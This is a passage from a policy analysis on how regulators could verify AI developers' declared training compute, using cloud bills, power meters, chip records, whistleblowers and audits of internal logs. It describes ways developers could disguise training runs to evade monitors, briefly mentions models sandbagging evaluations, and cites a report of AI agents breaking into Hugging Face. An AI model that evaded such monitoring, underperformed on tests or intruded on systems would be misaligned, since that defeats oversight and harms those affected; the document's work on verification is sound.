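California's fine can't deter a developer that gains more than $1 million from a false figure, even if the state catches every one. The state might find several violations, since a company that wrongly considers itself below the threshold may fail to publish more than one required document. Ten violations would raise the maximum to $10 million, which is still small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The EU's fine is a much stronger deterrent for large companies. But both fines are maximums, and a developer will probably expect to pay less.

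Taking away the gain from a false figure can matter more than raising the fine. If California could do so, a false figure worth $5 million would become unprofitable once the chance of detection passed 83 percent. With a €600 million fine and the gain taken away, a false figure worth €900 million would become unprofitable above a 60 percent chance of detection. The Commission can remove some of the gain by restricting a model's sale in the EU, but it can't recover a year of extra revenue.

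The chance of being caught also depends on whether the regulator can prove its case. Suppose the Commission checks a fifth of declarations, notices half of the false ones it checks and proves 30 percent of those cases. A false declaration then has a 3 percent chance of being fined, so a €600 million fine has an expected cost of €18 million. If developers had to produce their own logs and the Commission could then prove 80 percent of cases, the expected cost would be €48 million. A false declaration worth €30 million to the developer would be profitable without the log requirement but not with it, even if the number of inspections stayed the same.

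A regulator can also choose which declarations to check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an inspector who can set a different chance of an audit for each possible report. The chance of a check should be highest just under a threshold and fall gradually for lower figures. If the Commission always checked declarations between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and ignored the rest, a dishonest developer would declare 7 × 10^24.

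### Rewarding those who correct themselves

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) finds that the law can offer a smaller penalty to people who report their own violations without weakening deterrence, if that penalty is about what they would pay on average by staying silent. The authorities save the cost of finding those who report, and people who dislike risk can exchange the chance of a large penalty for a certain, smaller one.

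A developer might discover after filing that it had left out a batch of synthetic data and that its model was above the threshold. If it had a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined €600 million, staying silent would have an expected cost of €60 million. If a voluntary correction cost €50 million, the developer would do better to report the mistake, and the Commission would learn the correct figure without investigating.

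The offer works only if developers face a real chance of being caught. If that chance is 0.1 percent, staying silent costs a developer €600,000 on average, and no developer thinking only of money would pay more than that to correct its figure. The regulator could waive the penalty entirely, but a developer that corrected its figure would still take on the duties it had avoided. Regulators would therefore still need to check declarations, though self-reporting can reduce how much checking they have to do.

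Idaho lets claimants amend their water-right claims freely until a final deadline, after which they need good cause. A similar period would suit compute declarations, particularly since the EU asks for notice before a developer has finished training and knows the true total.

### Limits on what compute is used for

All of this assumes that the law counts total training compute and that developers want the count to be low. Rules that limit particular uses would change what developers are tempted to misstate.

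AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests requiring American companies to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. The Institute for Progress proposes that policy encourage companies to move compute from risky automated AI research to uses such as serving customers once that research passes a set threshold.

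Under a 70 percent rule, a company with 100 million chip-hours would need to use 70 million for customers. If it had used only 50 million for them, it would be tempted to relabel another 20 million as customer use, like a farmer who claims to have irrigated more land than he did. Even a developer far above every compute threshold, which has no reason to understate its total today, would have a reason to misstate how it used its compute.

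The regulator would then have to treat the compute declared for serving customers as a maximum, as Idaho treats a claim to water, and not count undocumented hours towards the 70 percent. The figure declared for training would remain a minimum.

Allowances based on past use would similarly tempt companies to overstate that use. Bornstein and Bedi describe "grandfathering", a method from carbon markets in which each company's allowance is a fixed fraction of its historical level. If the fraction were 90 percent, a company that overstated its past compute by 10^26 FLOP would receive an allowance 9 × 10^25 FLOP too large. Western states have long had the same problem with water rights.

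Regulators could make false declarations of purpose unprofitable. AI Futures Project thinks auditors would struggle to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable, so it would require companies to publish the code and results of work they declare as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company could still use compute declared for safety to improve its models, but it would be paying for work that benefits its competitors. Auditors would then mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose.

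## What can power, cloud and chip records show about declared and undeclared compute?

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own compute, but chip sellers, cloud companies and power utilities also keep records for their own purposes. Developers can't easily alter these records. Most of them show how much compute a developer could have used, but very few show what the developer used it for.

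### What cloud companies record

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed large and small providers and read their privacy policies to find out what they record about customers.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers keep it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
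|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card details | Yes | Often |
| Billing | Chips requested, hours used | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Only by changing the workload, probably at some cost in performance |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | As for cluster records |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

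Billing records are the most useful of these records for checking a declared figure. The cloud company wants payment for every hour used and the customer doesn't want to pay for hours it didn't use, so both have a reason to correct errors.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how an audit of these records would work. The cloud company collects each customer's allocation logs and bills and applies the hardware formula to them. It then adds up the chip-hours of the customer's jobs and checks that the total matches the bill. If the customer paid for hours that don't belong to any job, the log is incomplete.

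A developer's total compute use can show that none of its jobs exceeded a threshold, even if nobody knows what the jobs were. A company whose rented chips could have performed at most 6 × 10^24 operations in a year can't have used more than 10^25 on them that year. Heim and colleagues make the general point that a customer's total use is an upper limit on the size of any single job. But this limit helps little with the largest developers, whose totals are many times higher than either threshold.

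A regulator could also use billing records to pick out the few customers worth investigating, if it chooses the right cut-off. Heim and colleagues say a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 percent utilisation, to reach 10^26 FLOP. At the H100's usual peak of 989 trillion operations per second, those chips would reach 1.6 × 10^26, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26. A regulator that looked only at customers with 60,000 chips or more could miss a run well above California's 10^26 threshold.

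Cloud companies generally can't inspect a customer's code or data, and they promise not to. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, points out that governments could require them to obtain and disclose more than usage records. That might show what a job was for, but it would also weaken the confidentiality that customers rely on when they put valuable models in the cloud.

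### Who is the customer?

Cloud billing records are of little use if the account is in the name of a shell company. Erben and colleagues discuss "know your customer" rules, which banks follow to prevent money laundering. Cloud companies would have to identify anyone with access to more than a set amount of compute, and find out who ultimately owns the business and what the compute is for. Executive Order 14110 included a basic version of these rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

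Customers can falsify much of the identity information that cloud companies now collect. But only a few customers can afford to train a frontier model, so a provider could investigate each of them thoroughly. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at code or data.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* outlines a stricter system. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before providing the chips. This would make it harder to rent compute for an undeclared run, whereas billing records are useful only after the fact. But a developer could still claim it wanted the chips to serve customers, and the cloud company would need a way to check that claim.

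### Can the records distinguish training from other work?

Large training runs tend to look different from other computing work. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips, keep them busy fairly constantly, produce regular patterns of traffic between machines and exchange little data with the internet. Serving a model to customers, by contrast, involves constantly exchanging data with the internet.

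In one cited result, software distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95 percent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. This is encouraging, but regulators have a slightly different task, which is to tell whether a very large job was training or something else. In such studies, researchers also ran most of the labelled jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so real customers' jobs would probably be more varied and harder to classify.

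Software that identifies large training runs with 95 percent accuracy would still produce many false alarms, because such runs are rare. Suppose a cloud company handles 2,000 big jobs in a year, and 20 of them are training runs that it should report. If the software is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it would find 19 of the 20 but also flag 99 of the other 1,980, so only about one flag in six would be correct. A flag would be a good enough reason to question a customer, but not to accuse one.

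None of the results Heim and colleagues cited came from tests against customers trying to disguise their work, and Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had yet run such tests systematically. Researchers have since begun to. The dataset in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) includes 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as serving customers or as non-AI work, along with 40 workloads that ran finished models and 19 non-AI workloads. Its classifier relies on telemetry, the readings that chips produce about their own activity. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) warns that whoever operates an Nvidia chip can falsify these readings or replay old ones. This matters less when a cloud company collects the readings from a customer's job than when a developer collects them from its own chips.

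Even a perfect detector of training would miss the generation of private synthetic data, which the EU also counts.

### How much compute can 100 megawatts provide?

A utility's electricity meter is useful because the developer doesn't operate it. Consider a data centre whose computing equipment draws a steady 100 megawatts for 90 days. If each H100 accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the calculation is:

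100 million watts ÷ 1,400 watts ≈ 71,400 chips

71,400 chips × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 5.55 × 10^11 chip-seconds

5.55 × 10^11 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The 0.4 is the utilisation, and the result is proportional to it:

| Utilisation | Compute in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 40% | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

Every figure in the table exceeds both the EU and California thresholds. The whole site would stay within California's 10^26 threshold only if utilisation were about 18 percent or lower.

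The least certain input is the figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia rates the chip alone at up to 700 watts, and the rest is an allowance for processors, memory, fans and network equipment. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip and 40 percent utilisation, the total would be 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 1.6 kilowatts it would be 1.9 × 10^26. If the 100 megawatts covered the whole site and a fifth of it went to cooling and other overheads, the total at 1.4 kilowatts would be about 1.8 × 10^26.

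The type of chip can make a larger difference. By the specifications Rahman lists, each chip in Nvidia's later GB200 system has a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, more than twice the H100's. If each chip used 2 kilowatts, the same electricity would provide 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. A regulator that assumes the site has H100s could therefore set its ceiling too low. To be safe, it should assume the most efficient chips the site might contain, the top of the usual utilisation range and the fastest number format developers use for training.

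Even then, 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP is only an upper limit on one model's training compute, reached if every chip worked on that model for all 90 days. If only a quarter of the chips did so, the model's total would be 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and if all of them were serving customers, it would be zero, but the meter reading would be the same. The total number of operations is also uncertain because, as Heim and colleagues note, electricity use doesn't rise in proportion to the operations a chip performs.

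An electricity reading can therefore disprove a declared figure that is too high but not one that is too low. It would cast doubt on a developer's claim to have used 4 × 10^26 FLOP to serve customers from this site, but it would not reveal that a developer had declared 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a training run that actually used 3 × 10^25.

A low power reading is more informative than a high one. At 60 percent utilisation, 3 megawatts of H100s can't quite reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so a regulator could rule out a run of that size over that period at a smaller site, provided the site didn't share the work with others.

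The energy-based cross-check that Erben and colleagues propose would need detailed data. A monthly bill for a site with a dozen projects wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't separate one project's electricity use from the rest.

### Detecting training from changes in power

Moment-to-moment changes in a site's power use contain more information than the total. Training repeats the same step many times, and when thousands of chips run each step in sync, the site's power draw rises and falls with each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking this rhythm even as its pace drifts.

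Simulations tested whether power readings could reveal a training run on a cluster that the operator claimed was running finished models. When the operator made no effort to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second. Billing meters usually record at intervals of several minutes or longer, so the regulator would probably have to install its own.

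They then tested eight ways of disguising a run, and only one defeated the method. The strongest form of that disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. The daily figure matters more because frontier training takes weeks.

In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same performance by 93 to 267 percent. At those rates, a run that would normally take 9 × 10^24 FLOP would need between 1.7 × 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^25, which puts it above the EU threshold. This is some evidence for Heim and colleagues' 2024 suggestion that disguises might take too many extra resources to be worthwhile.

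However, all the site-level power data were simulated. A real data centre may run many jobs at once, and the power used by its cooling equipment also varies, so the method needs testing on real sites before a regulator relies on it.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* used real measurements from only one chip, an Nvidia H200. A probe recorded its electric current in five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Software then distinguished training from running a finished model and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it hadn't seen before. The developers also prepared the software for attempts to disguise training. For three of the four disguises tested, it then caught at least 99 percent of training, although its preparation had not included that disguise.

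In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues have now published such a rate, but only for simulated sites. Their method can show that training is probably happening where a developer says there is none. It can't show how many operations went into a particular model, so it is better suited to finding undeclared runs than to correcting declared figures.

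### Counting chips and finding data centres

A regulator can't examine a site's electricity use if it doesn't know the site exists. Erben and colleagues suggest a map of large clusters and their owners, which regulators could compile from companies' public statements, reporting duties like those in Executive Order 14110 and their own monitoring. They also propose that chip sellers disclose large sales.

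Chip sales records are promising because so few companies are involved. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. But sales records become less accurate as owners resell, move or discard chips, and smuggled chips may never appear under their real owner's name.

Even an accurate chip count gives only a very loose limit on how much training a developer could have done. Meta said it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Running all year, these could supply about 3.1 billion chip-hours. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million, or 1 percent of that, so even an exact chip count would not reveal whether Meta had trained one such model that year or twenty.

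Satellite images can help check the list of sites by showing a large building that is missing from it, and infrared images can show the heat that a data centre gives off. But an image can't show how many chips are in a building or what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement, less robust than its main methods.

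Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because these may be hard to detect and improvements in distributed training will let many separate sites work as one. In their simplest version, which needs no new technology, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Tracking chips seems the better approach because a missing chip matters wherever it has gone, but it would work only if most countries agreed to the inspections.

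### Estimating compute from a model's performance

A regulator can also estimate compute without any records, by testing the finished model. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer errors in predicting unseen text, and researchers can use that error rate to predict benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues suggest working backwards from a model's benchmark scores to its compute, for example to spot-check models that developers declare to be clearly below the threshold.

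The estimate can easily be wrong by more than the regulator can tolerate. Rahman uses a published estimate that pre-training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a new model trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP could match a two-year-old model that took 3 × 10^25. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can save up to a further factor of ten, so if the developer also used it, the true figure might be as low as 3.3 × 10^23. Judged by the old scores, the new model would appear to be above the EU threshold when it was far below.

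Errors in the other direction can also occur if a developer trains or instructs a model to do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that the developer uses only internally has no public scores.

If a developer declares 10^24 FLOP but its model scores as well as recent models trained with fifty times as much compute, the regulator has a good reason to ask for its compute bills.

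### People who know about the run

Employees can reveal what the chips were doing, which the other sources don't show. An engineer may know that the company trained a second model, or that it recorded a month of synthetic data generation as customer traffic. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches. Erben and colleagues propose protecting cloud companies' staff as well as developers'.

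Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and think they could help with every part of verification. But they are unsure how effective the programmes would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

An undeclared run is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 18 percent if 10 people know and 64 percent if 50 know. This assumes that they decide independently, which is optimistic about detection, because colleagues influence one another and often hold shares in the same company. A developer could also limit how many people know the total compute used. The engineer who runs the pre-training may not know how much compute another team used to generate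 the data.

The regulator learns little if nobody reports anything, but a report can give it the name of a model and a place to look.

### Subtracting what the developer can account for

None of these sources can establish by itself that a declaration is complete. For that, a regulator needs compute accounting, which combines them.

Heim and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an estimate of how much compute a customer consumed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the full version, in which a developer proves that it did not train a model above a threshold. The developer has to verify all the work its data centres did, and show that none of it contributed to such a model and that it adds up to the data centres' total capacity.

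At the 100-megawatt site discussed earlier, the regulator first counts the chips, using sales records and the site's power draw, and multiplies the count by the hours in the period to get total chip-hours. It then subtracts the chip-hours for each use it has verified and for the time the chips were idle. The amounts below are invented.

| 71,400 H100s over 90 days | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
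| Total capacity | 154 |
| Minus the declared training run | −40 |
| Minus serving customers | −80 |
| Minus other verified work | −10 |
| Minus idle time and repairs | −12 |
| **Unexplained remainder** | **12** |

At 40 percent utilisation, 12 million chip-hours provide 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 60 percent they provide 2.6 × 10^25. The regulator can therefore rule out an undeclared run above California's threshold at this site during those 90 days, but not one above the EU threshold.

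Checking the declared run more carefully wouldn't explain the other 12 million chip-hours, even if the regulator confirmed the declared 40 million exactly.

A regulator could rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP at 60 percent utilisation only if the remainder were below about 4.7 million chip-hours, or 3 percent of the site's capacity. At a site ten times as large, the remainder would have to be below 0.3 percent. The largest developers therefore have to account for their compute most precisely.

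Customer use is the biggest entry and the hardest to verify. Overstating it by 5 percent would conceal 4 million chip-hours, almost enough for a model at the EU threshold. Bills and traffic records can confirm that the developer had many customers, but some of the chips supposedly serving them may have been producing synthetic data. Idle time is easier to check because machines use considerably more power when they are working.

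Chip-hours are a better unit for the subtraction than FLOP because they include time spent recalculating intermediate results, which declared FLOP leave out.

Regulators also have to add up the remainders from different sites and periods. Four million unexplained chip-hours in one quarter are too few for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the same amount in each of four quarters is more than enough.

### Developers with their own data centres

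Compute accounting is easiest when a developer rents all its compute from one cloud company. Some developers, including Google and Meta, train models in their own data centres, so no outside company bills them for the chip-hours. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that cloud records are less valuable when the developer and the cloud company are closely integrated or the same business.

For these companies, the chip seller's invoices and the utility's meter readings may be the only routine records that outsiders produce. These records can help check the total at the top of the table, but not the subtractions from it. Checking those would require an audit of the company's internal logs or hardware that can report its own use.

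### Work spread over several providers or sites

When a developer rents from several cloud companies, each company's bill shows only part of the developer's total use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore says that auditing customers' compute would probably require a system for cloud companies to share information. This may raise competition concerns, since the companies would be exchanging details about their customers.

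Heim and colleagues argue that a threshold set slightly above current models would limit the problem. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much compute, so a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold at each. This is true for a model that exceeds the threshold tenfold, but a developer whose model only slightly exceeds it would need just two. The EU threshold is also already below the compute used to train several existing models.

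Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that regulators could probably detect training runs split between providers. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, that these companies identify their customers, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. These are reasonable assumptions about what cloud companies could do, but such a reporting system largely doesn't exist yet.

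Rahman is more pessimistic about developers that use their own hardware. He concludes that distributed training could produce models that exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, using hardware that falls below every proposed monitoring threshold. This conclusion rests on a simulation that extrapolates well beyond published experiments, so the exact scale is uncertain. Rahman also concludes that chip registries, combined with whistleblower programmes, inspections and conventional intelligence work, could make such training detectable again.

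The two papers are compatible, because central reporting would cover rented chips and a registry would also cover chips that nobody rents out. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish accounting for known data centres from showing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Even a small unexplained remainder gives the regulator no information about chips it never counted.

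### Data centres outside the regulator's reach

Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that around 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe. The figure is only a rough guide to the EU's difficulty in obtaining records, since it counts small and very large data centres equally, and the share of AI chips outside Europe may be different. But it means the Commission would need foreign governments' help, or have to enforce EU law abroad, to get many of the records it wants.

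The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction to avoid checks based on where chips are or where sellers shipped them. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government would then share some information with its partners. This might work between the EU and the United States, though courts have twice struck down their agreements on transferring personal data.

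Erben and colleagues also consider a voluntary system, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to prove they have complied. By itself, this system would mostly attract developers whose records look good. It would be more useful if the law assumed that undocumented chip-hours went to training, because a developer that refused to provide records would then be worse off.

The Commission may already be able to get some of these records from the developer instead of a foreign cloud company. Article 91 lets it demand information from the developer, which could include bills for chips in Virginia or Singapore. Because the developer could alter or withhold bills, the Commission should ask the cloud company to confirm that they are genuine and that there are no others.

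## Can outside auditors check a developer's own usage logs?

A developer that trains models in its own data centres keeps the only detailed record of what its chips did. An outside auditor could inspect that record. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a plan for how such an audit might work.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. He wants these disclosures mainly as a first step towards "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability. He argues that nearly every pacing rule would need them, because a company could otherwise break the rule using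 unmonitored chips. He rates his confidence in the argument as medium.

A compute-use disclosure gives the share of a company's total compute that goes to each use, while under the EU AI Act developers report how many FLOP went into a particular model. Both figures would have to come from the same internal logs, so an auditor would face many of the same problems checking either one.

### What the company would log

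*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure in which the company first builds a database of every workload it runs, measured in GPU-hours. Each entry gives the chip type, the time, and details that depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | Other details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, any jobs it started, and the AI agent that launched it, if there was one |
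| Serving customers | Customer's account, model, number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Account, model, number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | Owner, model, number of tokens, and the workload it was monitoring |

For the last three kinds, the log also includes the text of the exchange, unless the company has agreed not to retain it. Some business customers insist on such agreements, so an auditor could count the GPU-hours their requests used but could not read the requests.

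The log entry on whether output feeds into training would help auditors separate synthetic data generation from customer traffic, which power meters can't do. But the company writes the entry itself, so the auditor still needs a reason to believe it.

Research entries don't have to name the model the work contributed to. To check a figure under the EU AI Act, an auditor would need to identify the model from the code and datasets, or ask for an extra database field that names it. The auditor would then have to convert the GPU-hours into operations using the hardware formula, with the usual uncertainty about utilisation.

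### One unit for different chips

Large developers use several kinds of chip, so the company next converts all its hours to one unit, such as H100-hours. One of Nvidia's GB200 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s when chips are compared by peak speed. A company could defend a different ratio, since serving a model often depends more on how fast a chip moves data than on its peak speed.

The ratio used to convert between chip types affects the calculated share of compute that goes to research. Suppose a company spends 10 million GB200-hours on research and 10 million H100-hours on customers. If each GB200-hour counts as 2.3 H100-hours, research takes 70 percent of its compute. If each counts as 1.8, research takes 64 percent, calculated from the same log. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, which would at least let outsiders redo the calculation.

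### Which work counts as improving capabilities?

The company then uses AI software and human judgement to sort its workloads into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't. Capabilities work includes training more capable models, running experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and any internal use of models to support these. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.

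Dean and Larsen concede that the boundary between capabilities work and other work is hard to define precisely. They say the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute that isn't counted as capabilities. Counting mixed work as capabilities avoids many disputes about a project's main purpose. But an auditor would still have to judge whether a supposed safety project had large side benefits for capabilities, and the company's researchers would know far more about that than the auditor.

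An auditor checking compute under the EU AI Act would have to make other difficult distinctions, such as whether a batch of synthetic data was a failed experiment or part of a model's training. Financial auditors have detailed standards for such questions, but in February 2025, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* found only one openly available set of guidelines for counting compute, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The European Commission has since answered some of these questions in its guidelines.

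The last category is idle compute, which covers spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use. An idle chip runs no workload to log, so the company has to estimate this figure. It could easily inflate the estimate to explain missing hours, though auditors might detect this from power readings.

### What the public would see

Dean and Larsen give an example of the finished disclosure for a hypothetical company. Research that improves capabilities takes 64 percent of the compute, serving customers takes 19 percent, and 7 percent is idle. Classifiers that detect misuse and research that doesn't improve capabilities take 4 percent each. The remaining 2 percent also serves customers, but the company later trains on the results, so under the proposal it counts toward capabilities, bringing that total to 66 percent.

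In a second example, the company has moved compute to other uses. It now devotes 20 percent of the total to capabilities and 51 percent to serving customers.

A company might publish a breakdown of its compute use every two weeks, along with the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The report would also briefly describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. A researcher outside the company might recognise that one of them was really about making models more capable.

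Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their disclosures where misreporting is punishable. They suggest starting with the safety framework that large developers publish under California's SB 53, presumably because that law forbids materially false statements about whether a developer is following its framework. As soon as possible, they would move the disclosures to financial reports or put them under a law with penalties large enough to deter violations.

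Dean and Larsen expect this to improve checking inside the company as well. A chief executive who has to put their name to a figure, or a board that could be liable for it, has a reason to find out whether it is true. That seems plausible, but it helps only where the leadership wants the truth. The remaining risks they list include deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about.

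### How much could a company misreport?

Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version is "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown in AI development, which would put companies under strong commercial pressure to misreport. A company could falsify the log or leave work out of it, use compute outside its own systems, or put capabilities work in the wrong category.

The last two can occur without anyone planning to deceive. If a company is allowed to spend only a limited share of its compute on capabilities, its teams will tend to describe borderline projects as something else, and each description may be defensible. Dean and Larsen recommend that the reports expressly state that the company isn't doing this, which would make it harder for a company to call a large misclassification an oversight.

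The proposal's estimate is that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent, even under strong pressure. This figure comes from argument rather than measurement, because the system doesn't exist yet. In the version on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published quickly because the matter was urgent and that they aren't very confident in any given detail. A company could test the estimate by planting false entries in a log and counting how many the auditors found.

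Larsen and Dean model a cap of 15 percent on capabilities research. If the 6 percent figure is right and refers to a company's total compute, a company that reported exactly 15 percent could be using 21 percent, or 1.4 times its allowance. That would weaken the cap but not make it useless.

The same six percent error is much too large for checking compliance with a compute threshold. In the 100-megawatt example, six percent of the 154 million chip-hours would be about 9 million, enough for 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. For a company running 350,000 H100s all year, six percent would be enough to train Llama 3.1 405B six times. An audit could therefore confirm a company's broad priorities but miss a model above the EU threshold.

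*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* objects more generally to aggregate figures, arguing that a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and running models, would probably not be enough to rule out covert AI development. It calls for evidence of each workload, recorded so that the company can't later substitute a different one. The paper assumes two hostile states, which is a harder case than a regulator and a company under the same government. But its objection still applies to the published shares, since many different sets of workloads could add up to 64 percent. The objection is weaker against the auditor's version, because the proposed database contains individual workloads, provided the company can't rewrite entries before the auditor sees them.

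### How many entries would an auditor have to check?

A large developer runs far too many workloads for an auditor to investigate each one, but a random sample can be surprisingly effective. Suppose a share f of the logged compute is false, and the auditor picks n entries at random, giving each entry a chance in proportion to its GPU-hours. The probability that the sample includes at least one false entry is:

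1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the compute is false, each random check misses it with probability 1 − f, so n checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. If 6 percent of the compute is false, 30 checks have an 84 percent chance of finding some of it.

| False share of compute | 30 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 3% | 60% | 78% | 95% | Over 99% |
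| 6% | 84% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The number of checks an auditor needs depends on the share of logged workloads that are false, and hardly at all on the size of the log. But a large developer can hide a whole training run in a very small percentage of its workloads. An auditor would need nearly 1,000 checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding a false share of 0.3 percent.

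Auditors need to weight the sample by compute. In a log with 10,000 entries, for example, one disguised training run might account for 6 percent of the GPU-hours. An auditor making 30 checks would find it 84 percent of the time if entries were sampled in proportion to GPU-hours, but only 0.3 percent of the time if every entry had the same chance of selection.

The chance of finding mislabeled work also depends on which part of the log the auditor samples. In the illustrative disclosure, non-capabilities research takes 4 percent of the company's compute and customer workloads take 51 percent. If capabilities work using 1 percent of the total were labeled as non-capabilities research, 30 checks within that category would almost certainly find it. Thirty checks would have only about a 45 percent chance of finding the same amount among customer workloads. Auditors should therefore probably spend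 most of their effort on customer use, although the 30 published descriptions would cover only research.

These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every false entry they check. If 6 percent of entries are false and the auditor checks 30, the chance of catching at least one falls from 84 to 60 percent if the auditor recognises only half of the false entries they see, and to 30 percent if they recognise one in five. An auditor may easily spot a wrong number of GPU-hours by comparing the entry with the cluster's scheduling records, but if the hours are right and the stated purpose is false, someone has to read the code and understand what it was for.

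An auditor who checks 30 log entries and finds no problem can say with 95 percent confidence only that less than about 9.5 percent of all entries are false. Lowering that limit to 6 percent takes 49 clean checks. Both figures assume that the auditor can recognise every false entry.

Sampling the log can't reveal a workload that the company never logged. Lifland treats checking for hidden compute as a separate task from verifying that the visible compute follows the claimed allocation. To check for hidden compute, an auditor could reverse the procedure by choosing a chip and an hour at random and asking for the matching log entry. The formula would be the same, with f as the share of chip-hours missing from the log. But the auditor would need a complete list of the company's chips, including rented ones, which brings back the inventory problem from compute accounting.

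### Using AI to read the logs

A 2026 investigation gives some idea of how much material an auditor might have to read. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated a break-in by a swarm of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files from a message board.

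METR's small team used AI to analyse the material and spent roughly $400,000 on it. Its investigators were still unsure whether they could rely on the AI's output. The investigation also covered only one incident, whereas a compute audit would cover all of a company's work and might recur every two weeks.

Much of a compute audit would not need AI, because ordinary software can add up GPU-hours and compare them with bills, and sampling limits how much the auditor has to read. AI would be more useful for judging whether a project's code matches its stated purpose, but its mistakes would also be hardest to notice there. An auditor could plant false entries in the material to estimate how many the AI misses.

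AI auditors could also ease one of the companies' main objections, that auditors would learn commercial secrets. The AI Futures Project points out that people can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory once it has reported its findings. The report could still reveal some secrets, but it would contain far less than a human auditor might remember.

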